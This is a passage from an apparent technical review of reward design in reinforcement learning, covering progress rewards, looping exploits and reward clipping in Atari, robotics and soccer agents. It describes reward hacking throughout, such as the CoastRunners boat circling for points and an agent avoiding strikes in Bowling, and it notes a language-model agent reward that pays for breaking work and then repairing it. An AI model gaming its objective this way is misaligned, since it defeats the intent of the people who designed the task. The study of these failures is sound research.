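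Under the corrected reward, a rider who can only go in circles would do better to fall over, if the fall ends the episode. The penalty for a fall is only about 0.0064, while the discounted penalties for circling forever add up to about 0.18 at the γ of 0.99 that Bellemare and colleagues used. Even with the new reward, ordinary value iteration found no route to the goal when they divided each of the six state variables into eight or ten grid points, while their modified version of the Bellman equation did.

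Later agents managed without the shaping. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reviews work from about 20 years after the original, in which a single agent with a more advanced algorithm learned to ride to the target without falling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation for a real bicycle, with rewards for balance, matching a target speed and steering. An agent that has to match a commanded course gains nothing from riding in circles unless the command is to turn.

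### Soccer players and the ball

In an often-repeated story, David Andre and Astro Teller gave simulated soccer players a reward for touching the ball, and the players learned to stand beside it and vibrate, touching it as often as they could. As in the corridor, the small rewards add up. A player who touches the ball on every second step collects about 50 times the reward for one touch, so scoring is better only if a goal is worth more than that.

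However, Andre and Teller (1999) do not report this behaviour in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. Their team for the 1998 RoboCup simulation league learned by genetic programming, which varies and recombines programs and keeps the better ones. To reward progress, they gave each candidate team a score with several parts, ranging from getting near the ball and kicking it to scoring goals and winning the match. They scaled the parts so that each one outweighed all the lesser ones combined.

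Kicking, for instance, could change a player's score by at most about 0.01, while each goal changed it by 1 and the difference between winning and losing was 30. Players who had not yet learned to score could still improve by approaching and kicking the ball. Once a team could score, these smaller rewards had almost no influence. The reward for being near the ball was also capped, so a player could not keep collecting it. The team won one match, drew one and lost one, and finished in the middle of the rankings, behind 17 other teams.

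*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar imbalance, with a weight of 1,000 for a goal and 0.05 for velocity towards the ball. Even without discounting, a robot would have to move towards the ball at one unit of speed for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it does from one goal.

In drone volleyball, giving the progress reward a small weight is not enough, because a drone should approach the ball only at certain times. *VolleyBots* (2025) rewards movement towards the ball only when the drone is due to hit it. This condition removes any incentive to hover around the ball while another drone should be playing it. The paper reports that such shaping rewards significantly speed up learning in the complex tasks, where a reward for hits alone is often too rare.

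Penalizing lost progress can punish good play. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a soccer robot trained in the real world earns rewards for reducing its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. A good kick sends the ball away from the robot, so the robot would lose reward as its distance to the ball grew. The researchers therefore switch off the reward term for that distance after a successful dribble if the ball is moving towards the goal.

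This exception lets the robot earn a reward for catching up with a ball it has just kicked away. But the exception covers only balls moving towards the goal, so each repetition brings the ball closer to the goal. The reward for crossing the goal line is 10, and a small penalty for every step discourages delay.

The robot's estimate of the ball's position can also be wrong, and a sudden correction would look like progress. The researchers therefore counted the progress terms only while the robot tracked the ball without interruption. That rule alone would create a new loop, in which the robot looks away, retreats without losing reward, looks back and earns the approach reward again. A separate penalty discourages this by growing with the time since the robot last saw the ball, up to half a second. The researchers also judged real goals separately from the training reward, because the ball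 estimate sometimes registered a goal that had not happened.

### Loops in a game's own score

An agent can go in circles even when the designer adds no progress reward, if the game's own score includes rewards that can be collected repeatedly. In CoastRunners, the boat race from the first section, OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but by circling it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

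Targets along a route measure progress only if the agent has to advance to collect more of them. Suppose a target reappears every 20 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, hitting it every time is worth 1/(1 − γ²⁰), or about 5.5 times the reward for hitting it once. Three such targets in a small circle are worth as much as 16 or 17 targets spread along the track, even if the agent could hit all of those at once.

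A marker that counts only once, or only in the right order, prevents this. Klassen describes a grid world from the original work on potential-based shaping in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The agent can't raise it again by returning to an old flag, because the state includes which flags it has already collected. A boat race could use the number of checkpoints passed in the same way.

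Toromanoff and colleagues found loops in five Atari games when they re-tested Rainbow and a stronger version of it under the SABER rules. In Bank Heist, the player drives between towns and collects bonuses. The agent learned that the bonuses reappeared whenever it changed level, so it kept collecting the same one until time ran out. It found this small, steady reward quickly and pursued it for the rest of training. Toromanoff and colleagues report very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. SABER's five-minute limit on play without a reward can't stop a loop that keeps earning points.

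The boat and the Bank Heist agent failed in different ways. The boat's loop scored very well and failed only at the informal goal of finishing the race, so a better learner would have had no incentive to stop. The Bank Heist agent scored poorly because it kept collecting a small, easily found reward, and better exploration or a longer horizon might have led it to a higher-scoring way to play. Toromanoff and colleagues describe only the Bank Heist loop in detail, and they trained each agent just once on most games, so the list doesn't show how often each loop appears.

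In Kangaroo, where the player has to climb to a captured joey, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* added a progress reward to bring the agent back to the task. The reward is proportional to movement in the direction that leads to the joey, which switches between left and right with each platform. The agent loses reward at the same rate for moving the wrong way. It also gains reward for moving up, at a fifth of the horizontal rate.

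This reward follows the route the player has to take instead of the straight line to the joey, and it prevents the simple back-and-forth loop. But it still isn't potential-based. If the player could climb at one end of a platform, cross the next platform and drop safely from its far end, every horizontal step of the circuit would earn a reward, and the losses from dropping would only cancel the gains from climbing. The reward is safe only if the game has no such way down.

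### When the way forward leads back

The opposite failure occurs in Sonic when an agent avoids losing progress and so never gets past an obstacle. In the benchmark by Nichol and colleagues, the cumulative reward is proportional to the player's horizontal distance from the start, so moving right earns a positive reward and moving left a negative one. These rewards add up to 9,000 by the end of a level, whatever its length. Finishing also earns a bonus that falls steadily from 1,000 to zero over 4,500 steps, or about five minutes.

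Because the reward comes on almost every step, agents make progress quickly on new levels. But Nichol and colleagues call the reward deceptive, because players often have to go backwards for a long time. In one level of the first game, the player has to run right, then back left, then right again by another path. An average human player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the earlier distance and start earning more reward.

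For an agent, even a short retreat can look like a bad choice. Suppose that the player has to go back for D steps and return for D steps before moving on, always at the same speed. Each step right earns p, each step left costs p, and the level then continues forever. The detour is worth

p(2γᴰ − 1)/(1 − γ)

while standing still at the obstacle is worth 0. The detour is better only if γᴰ is above one half. At a γ of 0.99, D can be at most 68 steps, which is about 4.5 seconds at Sonic's 15 steps per second. A 20-second detour needs 150 steps in each direction. An agent that maximises this return perfectly would therefore stand still forever, even though unlimited progress lies beyond the detour. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the limit to about 46 seconds in each direction.

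Nichol and colleagues instead removed the penalty for backtracking by rewarding their agents during training only when the player reached a new furthest point in the episode. The same detour is then always worth slightly more than standing still. A detour of 20 seconds is worth about 4.9p and one of 30 seconds about 1.1p, whereas a player with open ground ahead expects 100p. The change gave Rainbow a "sizable performance boost", though the paper does not give its size.

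The new reward only stops discouraging the agent from turning back. As Nichol and colleagues point out, it gives no information about when or how to turn back, and the agent still has to find the detour by chance. They evaluated agents by the original reward on 11 test levels, with a million steps of play on each. In joint training, the agent first practised on the training levels.

| Player | Mean score on the test levels |
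|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK, a scripted method that ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| Rainbow with joint training | 2,969 |
| PPO with joint training | 3,128 |
| Humans, after two hours of practice | 7,438 |

JERK explores with a simple script and replays the action sequences that earned the most reward. It beat PPO without looking at the screen, which shows that an agent can get far in these levels by remembering what worked, and that PPO had learned little in a million steps.

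In 2018, OpenAI invited outside researchers to improve on these results in its *Retro Contest*. The launch post describes a PPO agent that slipped through the walls of a level to keep moving right, so the reward for distance also taught an agent to exploit a fault in the game. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the best score was 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, achieved by extending or tuning existing algorithms.

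The low scores can't be attributed to the progress reward alone. The benchmark tested whether agents could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar levels, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes their difficulties to the small number of training levels. None of these accounts compares levels that require backtracking with levels that don't.

### A goal behind a wall

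Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied the same problem with rewards based on the distance to a goal. Their agent receives one reward, at the end of each episode. It gets 1 if it finishes within a set distance of the goal and −d otherwise, where d is its remaining distance. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward, so this reward doesn't make the wrong behaviour optimal, whereas the reward for moving right in the corridor did.

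Rewarding progress can trap an agent while it is learning. For example, an agent might start in one arm of a U-shaped maze, with the goal in the other. At first it improves by moving straight towards the goal, until it reaches the wall between the arms. Any small change of course from there takes it further from the goal and lowers its reward, so training pushes it back to the wall, which is a local optimum. The agent would have to try most of the route around the wall in a single episode to discover that it leads to a higher reward.

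If the designer knows where the agent gets stuck, a further term can push it away from that point, which Trott and colleagues call an anti-goal. An unsuccessful episode then earns

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

where d(s, g) is the distance from the final position to the goal and d(s, ḡ) is the distance from it to the anti-goal. Suppose that the wall stops the agent 3 metres from the goal. Finishing there earns −3. Finishing 2 metres away from that spot and 4 metres from the goal earns −2, so the agent now gains by leaving the wall even though it ends up further from the goal. In a small test on a bent circular track, this term let the agent reach a goal that it had missed with the distance reward alone.

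A fixed anti-goal can create a new place for the agent to get stuck, and in a complicated maze the designer may not know where to put one. Sibling Rivalry, a method proposed by Trott and colleagues, finds anti-goals automatically. The agent plays two episodes with the same start and goal, and the end point of each becomes the anti-goal for the other. Early in training, the episode that ends nearer the goal is likely to have stopped at a local optimum. The algorithm therefore learns only from the other episode, unless the nearer one reached the goal or the two ended close together. Once the agent reaches the goal reliably, only the reward for success remains.

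Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry on a point moving through a two-dimensional maze and on a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, with five training runs for each. PPO with Sibling Rivalry learned to reach the goal in every run, while PPO with the plain distance reward never reached it in either maze. Two methods without the distance reward, one based on curiosity and one that relabels failed attempts as successes at a different goal, rarely found the goal.

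The results are strong evidence against rewarding straight-line distance to the goal in mazes designed to make that reward fail, but they don't show how often it misleads agents in ordinary tasks. Sibling Rivalry also needs whole episodes between updates and the ability to repeat a start and a goal exactly. Exact repetition is easy in a simulator and in many games, but much harder for a robot on a soccer field.

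An agent can also escape a local optimum by remembering places that looked unpromising. Go-Explore, a method from Uber, keeps an archive of the situations an agent has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It tries to visit every situation it can reach, whatever the reward, and its developers argue that this makes it less susceptible to deceptive rewards. An agent stopped at a wall can then resume from an earlier point on the route instead of having to give up its progress within a single episode.

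### When progress rewards do work

Progress rewards work best when the agent can't collect them twice and when a shorter measured distance usually means the agent is actually closer to the goal. Both conditions mattered in the lava game tested by Khabibullaev and Dandekar. Shaping by walking distance helped, but shaping by straight-line distance did not, and no agent learned to play when given a bonus it could collect repeatedly.

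A designer who can compute the walking distance to the goal can often keep an agent from circling or getting stuck. In a maze, this distance falls with every correct step, even when the step increases the straight-line distance to the goal. In Sonic, measuring distance along the route would have counted the run to the left as progress. But this requires a map, or at least a successful route to copy. Nichol and colleagues wanted agents that could play new levels, and horizontal position is available in every level without a map.

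If the designer can't measure the route, rewarding new best positions is usually safer than penalizing every retreat, provided the agent has access to its best position so far. A small weight on the progress reward also helps by limiting how much the agent can gain from going in circles, but in the corridor even 3 per cent of the final prize was too much. The soccer robot's ratio of 0.05 to 1,000 leaves a far wider margin.

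The evidence that progress rewards help is weaker than their popularity suggests. *VolleyBots* reports faster learning with shaping, but the soccer projects combine progress terms with many other rewards, and their results don't show how much the progress terms contributed. The bicycle example also shows that agents need progress rewards less as algorithms improve. The 1998 learner needed one to find a distant target, but for a stronger learner the same reward may only add a risk of failure.

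## How does clipping rewards change the way an agent plays?

Reward clipping limits every reward to a small range, so the same learning program can handle games that award single points and games that award thousands. But the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones, which changes how it plays some Atari games.

### One learning rate for many games

Mnih and colleagues trained the first version of DQN with every positive reward changed to 1, every negative reward changed to −1, and zeros left unchanged. They wanted to use the same learning rate, which controls how far each error moves the network's weights, in seven games with very different scores. They warned that clipping could hurt the agent's performance because "it cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

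Many later programs instead clip rewards to the range from −1 to +1. A reward of 0.3 stays at 0.3 under this rule, whereas the 2013 rule raises it to 1. On Atari the two rules give the same result, because scores change in whole points.

The scale of the rewards affects the size of the corrections to a network during learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that when the network's learning targets double, the corrections to its last layer double but those to its lower layers quadruple. Targets 1,600 times as large can therefore produce corrections about 2.6 million times as large in the lower layers. Across 57 Atari games, they found that the typical size of a correction varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by almost four with clipping. Some variation remains with clipping because games also differ in how often they give rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99,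 a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 100, while a reward of 1 every hundred steps gives at most 1.6.

Clipping is even more useful when a single network has to learn every game at once. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) reports such an experiment with IMPALA, a DeepMind agent, on the same number of games. The agent's median score reached about 60 per cent of the human level with clipped rewards but stayed near zero with raw rewards.

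### Clipping errors instead of rewards

The 2015 version of DQN also clipped its errors, and the two operations are easy to confuse. An error x is the difference between a learning target and the network's current estimate. Ordinary training minimises ½x², so an error of 1,600 pushes the network 1,600 times as hard as an error of 1. Many agents use the Huber loss instead, which Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, define as

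½x² if |x| ≤ 1, and |x| − ½ otherwise

The slope of the loss function stays between -1 and 1, so an error larger than 1 has no more effect on the update than an error of 1. A third operation, gradient clipping, limits the overall size of each update to the network's weights. Clark and colleagues use all three on Atari and list them as separate settings.

Unlike clipping errors, which changes how the agent learns, clipping rewards changes what it is trying to achieve. Suppose an action always earns a reward of 1,600 and ends the game, and the agent keeps its estimates in a table with a learning rate of 0.1. With errors clipped, the estimate rises by only 0.1 per update but still heads towards 1,600. With rewards clipped, the target is 1, so the estimate stops rising there.

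Clipping errors is not a full substitute, because it makes large values slow to learn. In this example, the estimate needs about 16,000 updates to come within one point of the right value, compared with about 70 when errors are unclipped. Clipping errors can also bias the estimates when rewards depend on chance. An action with a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 100 is worth 10 on average, but under the Huber loss the estimate settles at about 0.11, because nine small downward updates balance one clipped upward update. The objective is still the raw return, but the agent's estimates of it may be wrong.

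### More rewards instead of larger ones

Suppose an agent has time to collect either ten coins worth 1 each or a chest worth 50. Clipping reduces the chest's reward to 1, however large it was, but leaves the coins worth 10 in total, so the agent takes the coins.

If every non-zero reward is at least 1 in size, the clipped total for a game, before discounting, is

(number of steps with a gain) − (number of steps with a loss)

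Van Hasselt and colleagues write that clipping makes an agent optimise the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the resulting policy can be sensible under the clipped reward but poor under the true one.

The program clips rewards once per step rather than once per scoring event. It first adds up the points from the four frames between an agent's choices, so two coins collected within those frames count as one.

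Clipping does no harm in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or +1. It may also do little harm when the player doesn't have to choose between rewards. If there is time for both the coins and the chest, the clipped agent still has a reason to open the chest, and it finishes with all 60 points. Clipping distorts play when a large reward competes with small ones for time, or when it requires more risk.

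Clipping would do more damage in a task that gives a reward on every step. If a trading program earned between 5 and 500 per step, clipping would turn each reward into 1, which is a survival bonus. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that maximising reward frequency is a good heuristic for Atari but doesn't generalise to other domains. Most Atari games give rewards rarely and in amounts above 1, so a designer who clips rewards is relying on knowledge of the games.

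Clipping can also make learning harder. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations, and that clipping hides this difference from the agent.

### Ghosts, bowling pins and a kangaroo

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the chasing ghosts. Van Hasselt and Hessel report that a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1. Their agent trained on clipped rewards ate only pellets and never chased ghosts. An agent trained on unclipped rewards, with its learning targets rescaled automatically by a method called Pop-Art, hunted the ghosts and scored higher. The 2016 experiments also removed error clipping for the second agent, so the reward was not the only difference, but a switch from pellets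 to ghosts is what we would expect from the change in reward.

An agent trained on clipped rewards can still do well in this game, because clearing pellets earns many points. Clark and colleagues trained one that averaged 13,200, nearly twice the human baseline of 6,951. The expert player in Pohlen and colleagues' work reached 55,021.

Clipping does more harm in Bowling. Pohlen and colleagues consider a simplified game with one throw, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. In the full game, Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent, trained with clipped rewards, learned to avoid strikes and spares. They explain that a run of ten strikes brings a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent earns more by knocking pins down one at a time.

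Under the usual rules of bowling, a player has ten turns with up to two throws each. If the game gives a reward after each throw, a player who knocks down exactly one pin every time collects 20 clipped rewards and scores 20 points, which is no better than random play.

| Player | Rewards used in training | Bowling score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 23 to 35 |
| Rainbow | Clipped | 30 |
| Clark and colleagues' agent | Clipped | 63 |
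| Pohlen and colleagues' agent | Raw | 216 |
| Human baseline | None | About 160 |

Clark and colleagues' agent does very well in most other games, so its low score is striking. But the table can't show how much of the gap comes from clipping, because Pohlen and colleagues' agent also learned from human demonstrations and used a γ of 0.999. The higher γ should help in Bowling, where the points for a strike arrive late.

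The evidence is weakest for Kangaroo. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that their agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They mainly blame poor exploration, but conjecture that clipping made the problem worse because it would make a larger reward for changing level the same size as any other. Rainbow scored 14,638 and Clark and colleagues' agent 14,300, while the agent that learned from raw rewards scored 47,677. These scores fit the conjecture but don't confirm it, because the raw-reward agent also had demonstrations that could have shown it the later levels, whatever the size of the rewards.

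### Why clipping helps in Time Pilot

In Time Pilot the player shoots down aircraft, and destroying a mothership earns many points and leads to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that their unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, while the clipped agent ignored it and shot at anything that moved. The unclipped agent seemed to understand the game better, but the clipped agent's safer, more uniform play earned more points in the long run.

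They attribute this partly to the discount factor. At a γ of 0.99, only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds affect either agent's choices. The unclipped agent's choices therefore reflect the points for the mothership but not how advancing affects the rest of its game.

An invented game shows how this can happen. A steady player hits a target worth 100 points every 20 steps and survives for 3,000 steps. A bold player spends 50 steps attacking a mothership worth 2,000 points, then hits targets at the same rate but survives only another 1,000 steps on the harder level that follows.

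| Measure | Steady player | Bold player |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, raw rewards | 549 | 1,542 |
| Discounted return, clipped rewards | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Points in the whole game | 15,000 | 7,000 |

With raw rewards, the agent chooses the bold plan because the shorter life that results falls beyond its horizon. Clipping makes it choose the steady plan, because the mothership's reward no longer makes up for 50 steps without a hit. The steady plan is the better choice, but the agent still doesn't account for the shorter life. An agent with a long enough horizon would choose the steady plan even with raw rewards.

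So clipping biases the agent towards steady play, which helps when frequent small rewards go together with a long, high-scoring game. The unclipped agent did worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner as well as Time Pilot, although it scored much higher in Gopher and Centipede. Only the Time Pilot result comes with a description of how the agents played, so the other losses may have different causes, such as less stable learning.

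Limiting extreme rewards can also help an agent learn the intended task. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tested this on a two-link pendulum and a robot arm, whose rewards included a penalty for speed. Huge penalties from rare moments of high speed dominated the training of the value network. Capping the speed penalty reduced the network's errors and restored much of the performance where the raw reward had failed, and it did no harm where the raw reward already worked. The cap left the reward for position unchanged, whereas Atari clipping applies to every reward in the game.

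### What happens to losses

Clipping also changes which risks an agent takes. An attempt that gains R if it succeeds and loses P if it fails is worthwhile when the chance of success is above P/(P + R). Clipping makes this threshold one half whenever P and R are both at least 1. An agent that risks losing 100 to gain 1 should need a 99 per cent chance of success, but after clipping it accepts anything better than even odds. It also refuses a 1 per cent chance of gaining 100 at the risk of losing 1, which would be worth taking under the original rewards.

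Pitfall is a game of the second kind, where hazards can take away as little as 1 point and treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000. With raw rewards, an agent could lose 1 point almost 2,000 times on the way to a 2,000-point treasure and still come out ahead, but with clipping a single loss cancels out the treasure. The Uber researchers who developed Go-Explore found that clipping made learning "nearly impossible" in this game, because losses are common and treasures rare. They instead multiplied all rewards by 0.001, which kept them in proportion. Clipping may help explain why so many Atari agents learned to stand still in Pitfall, though treasures are also hard to find by chance.

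According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, a near-optimal run in Skiing takes about 500 steps, and the best reported score is −3,272. At 15 steps per second, the run lasts about 33 seconds, so the score is the negative of the time in hundredths of a second, and each step subtracts about 6.5 points. The five-second penalty for a missed gate therefore subtracts 500 points, far more than a single step does.

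After clipping, every step in Skiing gives a reward of −1, including the last. A player who misses every gate gets the same final reward as a player who misses none, so the clipped reward contains no information about the gates. The paper notes that Rainbow's clipping therefore prevents an agent from learning the game. Its own agent learned from unclipped rewards, with a γ of about 0.9998 to handle the delayed penalty. Clark and colleagues' clipped agent scored −7,938, compared with −4,336 for the human baseline.

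Clipping can reward an agent for repeatedly losing points and winning them back. Suppose the agent loses 5 points in one step and then regains them one at a time. Its score ends where it started, but its clipped rewards add up to −1 + 5 = 4.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this flaw in a reward for language-model agents, which work through tasks in several turns. The reward follows changes in a potential but clips each change to between −0.3 and 0.3. In a task with three dependent parts, an agent can gain 0.3 by breaking the first part and then repairing it, even though nothing has improved. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the data it examined, clipping affected only 0.4 to 5.2 per cent of turns.

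### Agents that still clip

Clipping remains common in Atari research. Clark and colleagues (2025) clip rewards to between −1 and +1 on Atari but not on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reduces rewards to −1, 0 or +1 for training and reports the raw game score. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the agent receives raw rewards but stores only their signs for learning, so it also learns from rewards of −1, 0 or +1.

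Agents trained on clipped rewards also serve as a baseline for newer kinds of player. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on Atari games. It compared them with agents trained on clipped rewards using the Sample Factory library, with each agent specialised in one game. The specialised agents ranked first in 14 of 16 games on raw points over 30 seconds of play. Clipped agents can evidently play many games well, though 30 seconds is too short to reveal much about long-term strategy.

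The reasons for clipping have changed little since 2013. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* gives two: it lets researchers use the same settings in every game, and it makes the numerical optimisation easier. Habit probably contributes too, since researchers who want to compare a new algorithm with published results have a reason to keep the old reward.

However, agents can score highly without clipping. In 2018, Pohlen and colleagues trained an agent on raw rewards, with the same settings in every game, and it beat the average human player in 40 of 42 games. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, MEME and Dreamer-v3, two agents that need more computing power, score 9.6 times the human level, compared with 7.4 for Clark and colleagues' clipped agent.

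## What has replaced reward clipping, and what does each replacement cost?

To train an agent on real game scores with the same learning parameters across many games, a designer has to control the size of the numbers the network learns from while preserving the difference between large and small rewards. Most methods that do this rescale the learning problem without changing the objective. Some also change the objective, though usually less than clipping does.

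### Where the rescaling happens

van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, distinguish three ways to apply a non-linear function to the usual learning target, r + γv: to the reward r, to the next state's value v, or to the whole target. Clipping transforms the reward. Learning then converges as reliably as before, but towards the best policy for a different reward. If the designer transforms the whole target instead, the agent can add up rewards on their original scale and compress only the sum.

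| Method | What it rescales | Can the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Each reward | Yes |
| Pop-Art | The learning targets, by their running mean and spread | No |
| Transformed Bellman operator | The learning targets, by a fixed curve | Only if outcomes depend on chance |
| Spectral decomposition | Parts of each reward, which the agent learns separately | No |
| Return normalisation | All rewards or returns, by one running number | No, unless the agent also gets fixed bonuses or penalties |
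| Two-hot prediction | The form of the network's output | No |

These answers assume accurate value estimates. A real network makes errors, and each method changes which errors it makes.

### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets. It trains the network on the normalised target

Ỹ = (Y − μ)/σ

and converts the network's output g back to the original scale as σg + μ.

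This creates a problem whenever μ and σ change, because the converted predictions for all states change with them, including those that were already right. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and a constant b, the new ones are

w_new = (σ/σ_new)w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the network correctly predicts 10 for some state. A few huge rewards then move μ to 50 and σ to 100. Without the adjustment, the prediction would jump to 100 × 10 + 50 = 1,050. The adjustment changes the network's output to −0.4, so the prediction stays at 100 × (−0.4) + 50 = 10.

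The algorithm updates μ and σ before it learns from a new target, which limits how much an unexpected target can disrupt learning. If the newest target has weight β in the running statistics, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β). For β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100 in every game.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the two parts of Pop-Art on a simple task, in which a network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their values. Once in every 1,000 examples, the target was 65,535. With ordinary training, the large targets required such a low learning rate that the network hardly improved between them. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed faster learning, but the network made large errors on the small numbers after each large one. Pop-Art, which does both, performed much better than either.

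They then trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates values less, on 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art and raw rewards, the typical size of a correction to the network ranged from roughly 1 to 20 in 95 per cent of the games. This range spans less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four with clipping and more than six with neither clipping nor Pop-Art.

The scores improved much less than the corrections did. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference in human-normalised score was only +0.4 per cent. The mean difference was +34 per cent, so large gains in some games pulled up the average. The researchers aimed only to remove clipping without losing performance, and the results support that.

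Pop-Art may not help when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game, using A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. The experiment multiplied all rewards by a constant, with 12 training runs per setting. A score near zero is about as good as random play.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
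|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art helped the agent handle huge rewards but not tiny ones. This may be because of a lower limit on σ, which van Hasselt and colleagues suggest for numerical safety. Such a limit would stop the algorithm from enlarging very small targets.

### The transformed Bellman operator

Pohlen and colleagues compress the learning target with a fixed curve, so their agent needs no running statistics. The curve is

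h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. The network learns compressed values, and its target is

h(r + γh⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′)))

The agent uses the inverse function h⁻¹ to restore the next state's value to the original scale, adds the reward, and compresses the result with h. The addition happens on the original scale, so this differs from taking the square root of each reward. In the second section's example, square roots made five coins worth 1 each look better than a prize of 10. With this method, the agent compares h(5) ≈ 1.5 with h(10) ≈ 2.4 and correctly chooses the prize.

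In a deterministic game, where each action has only one possible outcome, the compressed values converge to h(Q\*). Because h is increasing, the action with the highest compressed value is still the best one.

The guarantee fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent then averages compressed values. A certain 40 has a compressed value of about 5.8, while an even chance of 0 or 100 has an average compressed value of about 5.0. The agent therefore takes the certain 40, although the gamble averages 50 before compression. It would take any certain amount above about 32 over the gamble. With losses the bias reverses, and the agent prefers an even chance of losing 0 or 100 to a certain loss of 40.

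Transforming only the next state's value can have the same effect. *General non-linear Bellman equations* gives an example in which a safe action leads to a state worth 1, while a risky one leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode. The risky action is worth twice as much on average. But if the agent replaces the usual γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1, with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the safe action is worth 0.41 and the risky one 0.13.

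The guarantee for Pohlen and colleagues' method assumes a deterministic environment. The original Atari games are deterministic, but the SABER rules randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent trained under them.

Randomness in a game also weakens the guarantee that learning converges on one answer. The proof for games with randomness requires γ to be below 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and h⁻¹. Those slopes are 0.51 and 100, so γ must be below about 0.02, but Pohlen and colleagues used 0.999. Learning can still converge with a γ above the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

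When the researchers removed the curve and trained on uncompressed targets in six games, learning remained stable but scores were significantly worse. Replacing the curve with Pop-Art also gave significantly worse results overall, though the agent still learned in some games.

That comparison may be unfair to Pop-Art. A quarter of each training batch came from human demonstrations, so the network trained on highly rewarding states before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted. Pohlen and colleagues suggest this explanation. An agent that starts with random play and finds large rewards gradually would not have the same problem.

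### Rewards that grow during a game

Pop-Art and target compression reduce differences in scale between games, but rewards can also vary widely within one game. In Video Pinball, for example, the player can build up a multiplier that raises the points for each hit. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the large rewards late in such a game can dominate training. The agent then plays the early part worse and no longer reaches the later part.

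Their alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into components. Imagine pouring the reward into a row of buckets that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, filling each before starting the next. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and puts 3.5 into the third, so its components are 1, 1, 0.875 and then zeros. In general, with base b and buckets numbered from 0, component i is

rᵢ = sign(r) × clamp((|r| − (bⁱ − 1)/(b − 1))/bⁱ, 0, 1)

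where "clamp" limits the result to between 0 and 1. Multiplying each component by the size of its bucket and adding up gives back the reward: 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5.

The first component is the same as the reward clipped to between −1 and +1. Clipping therefore keeps the first bucket and discards the rest, while Spectral DQN learns a separate value for every bucket. No component's return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the agent chooses actions by the weighted sum

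Q(s, a) = Σ bⁱQᵢ(s, a)

With a table of values, this method behaves exactly like ordinary Q-learning as long as the buckets can hold the largest reward. With base 2, 21 buckets hold rewards up to about two million.

The method helps a neural network because the designer can stop the largest buckets from dominating its training. Dann and Thangarajah made two extreme games to test this. Ponglantis starts as Pong and, once the player has scored ten points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Exponential Pong doubles the rewards with every point the player scores. Dann and Thangarajah trained each agent five times.

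| Agent | Ponglantis | Exponential Pong |
|---|---|---|
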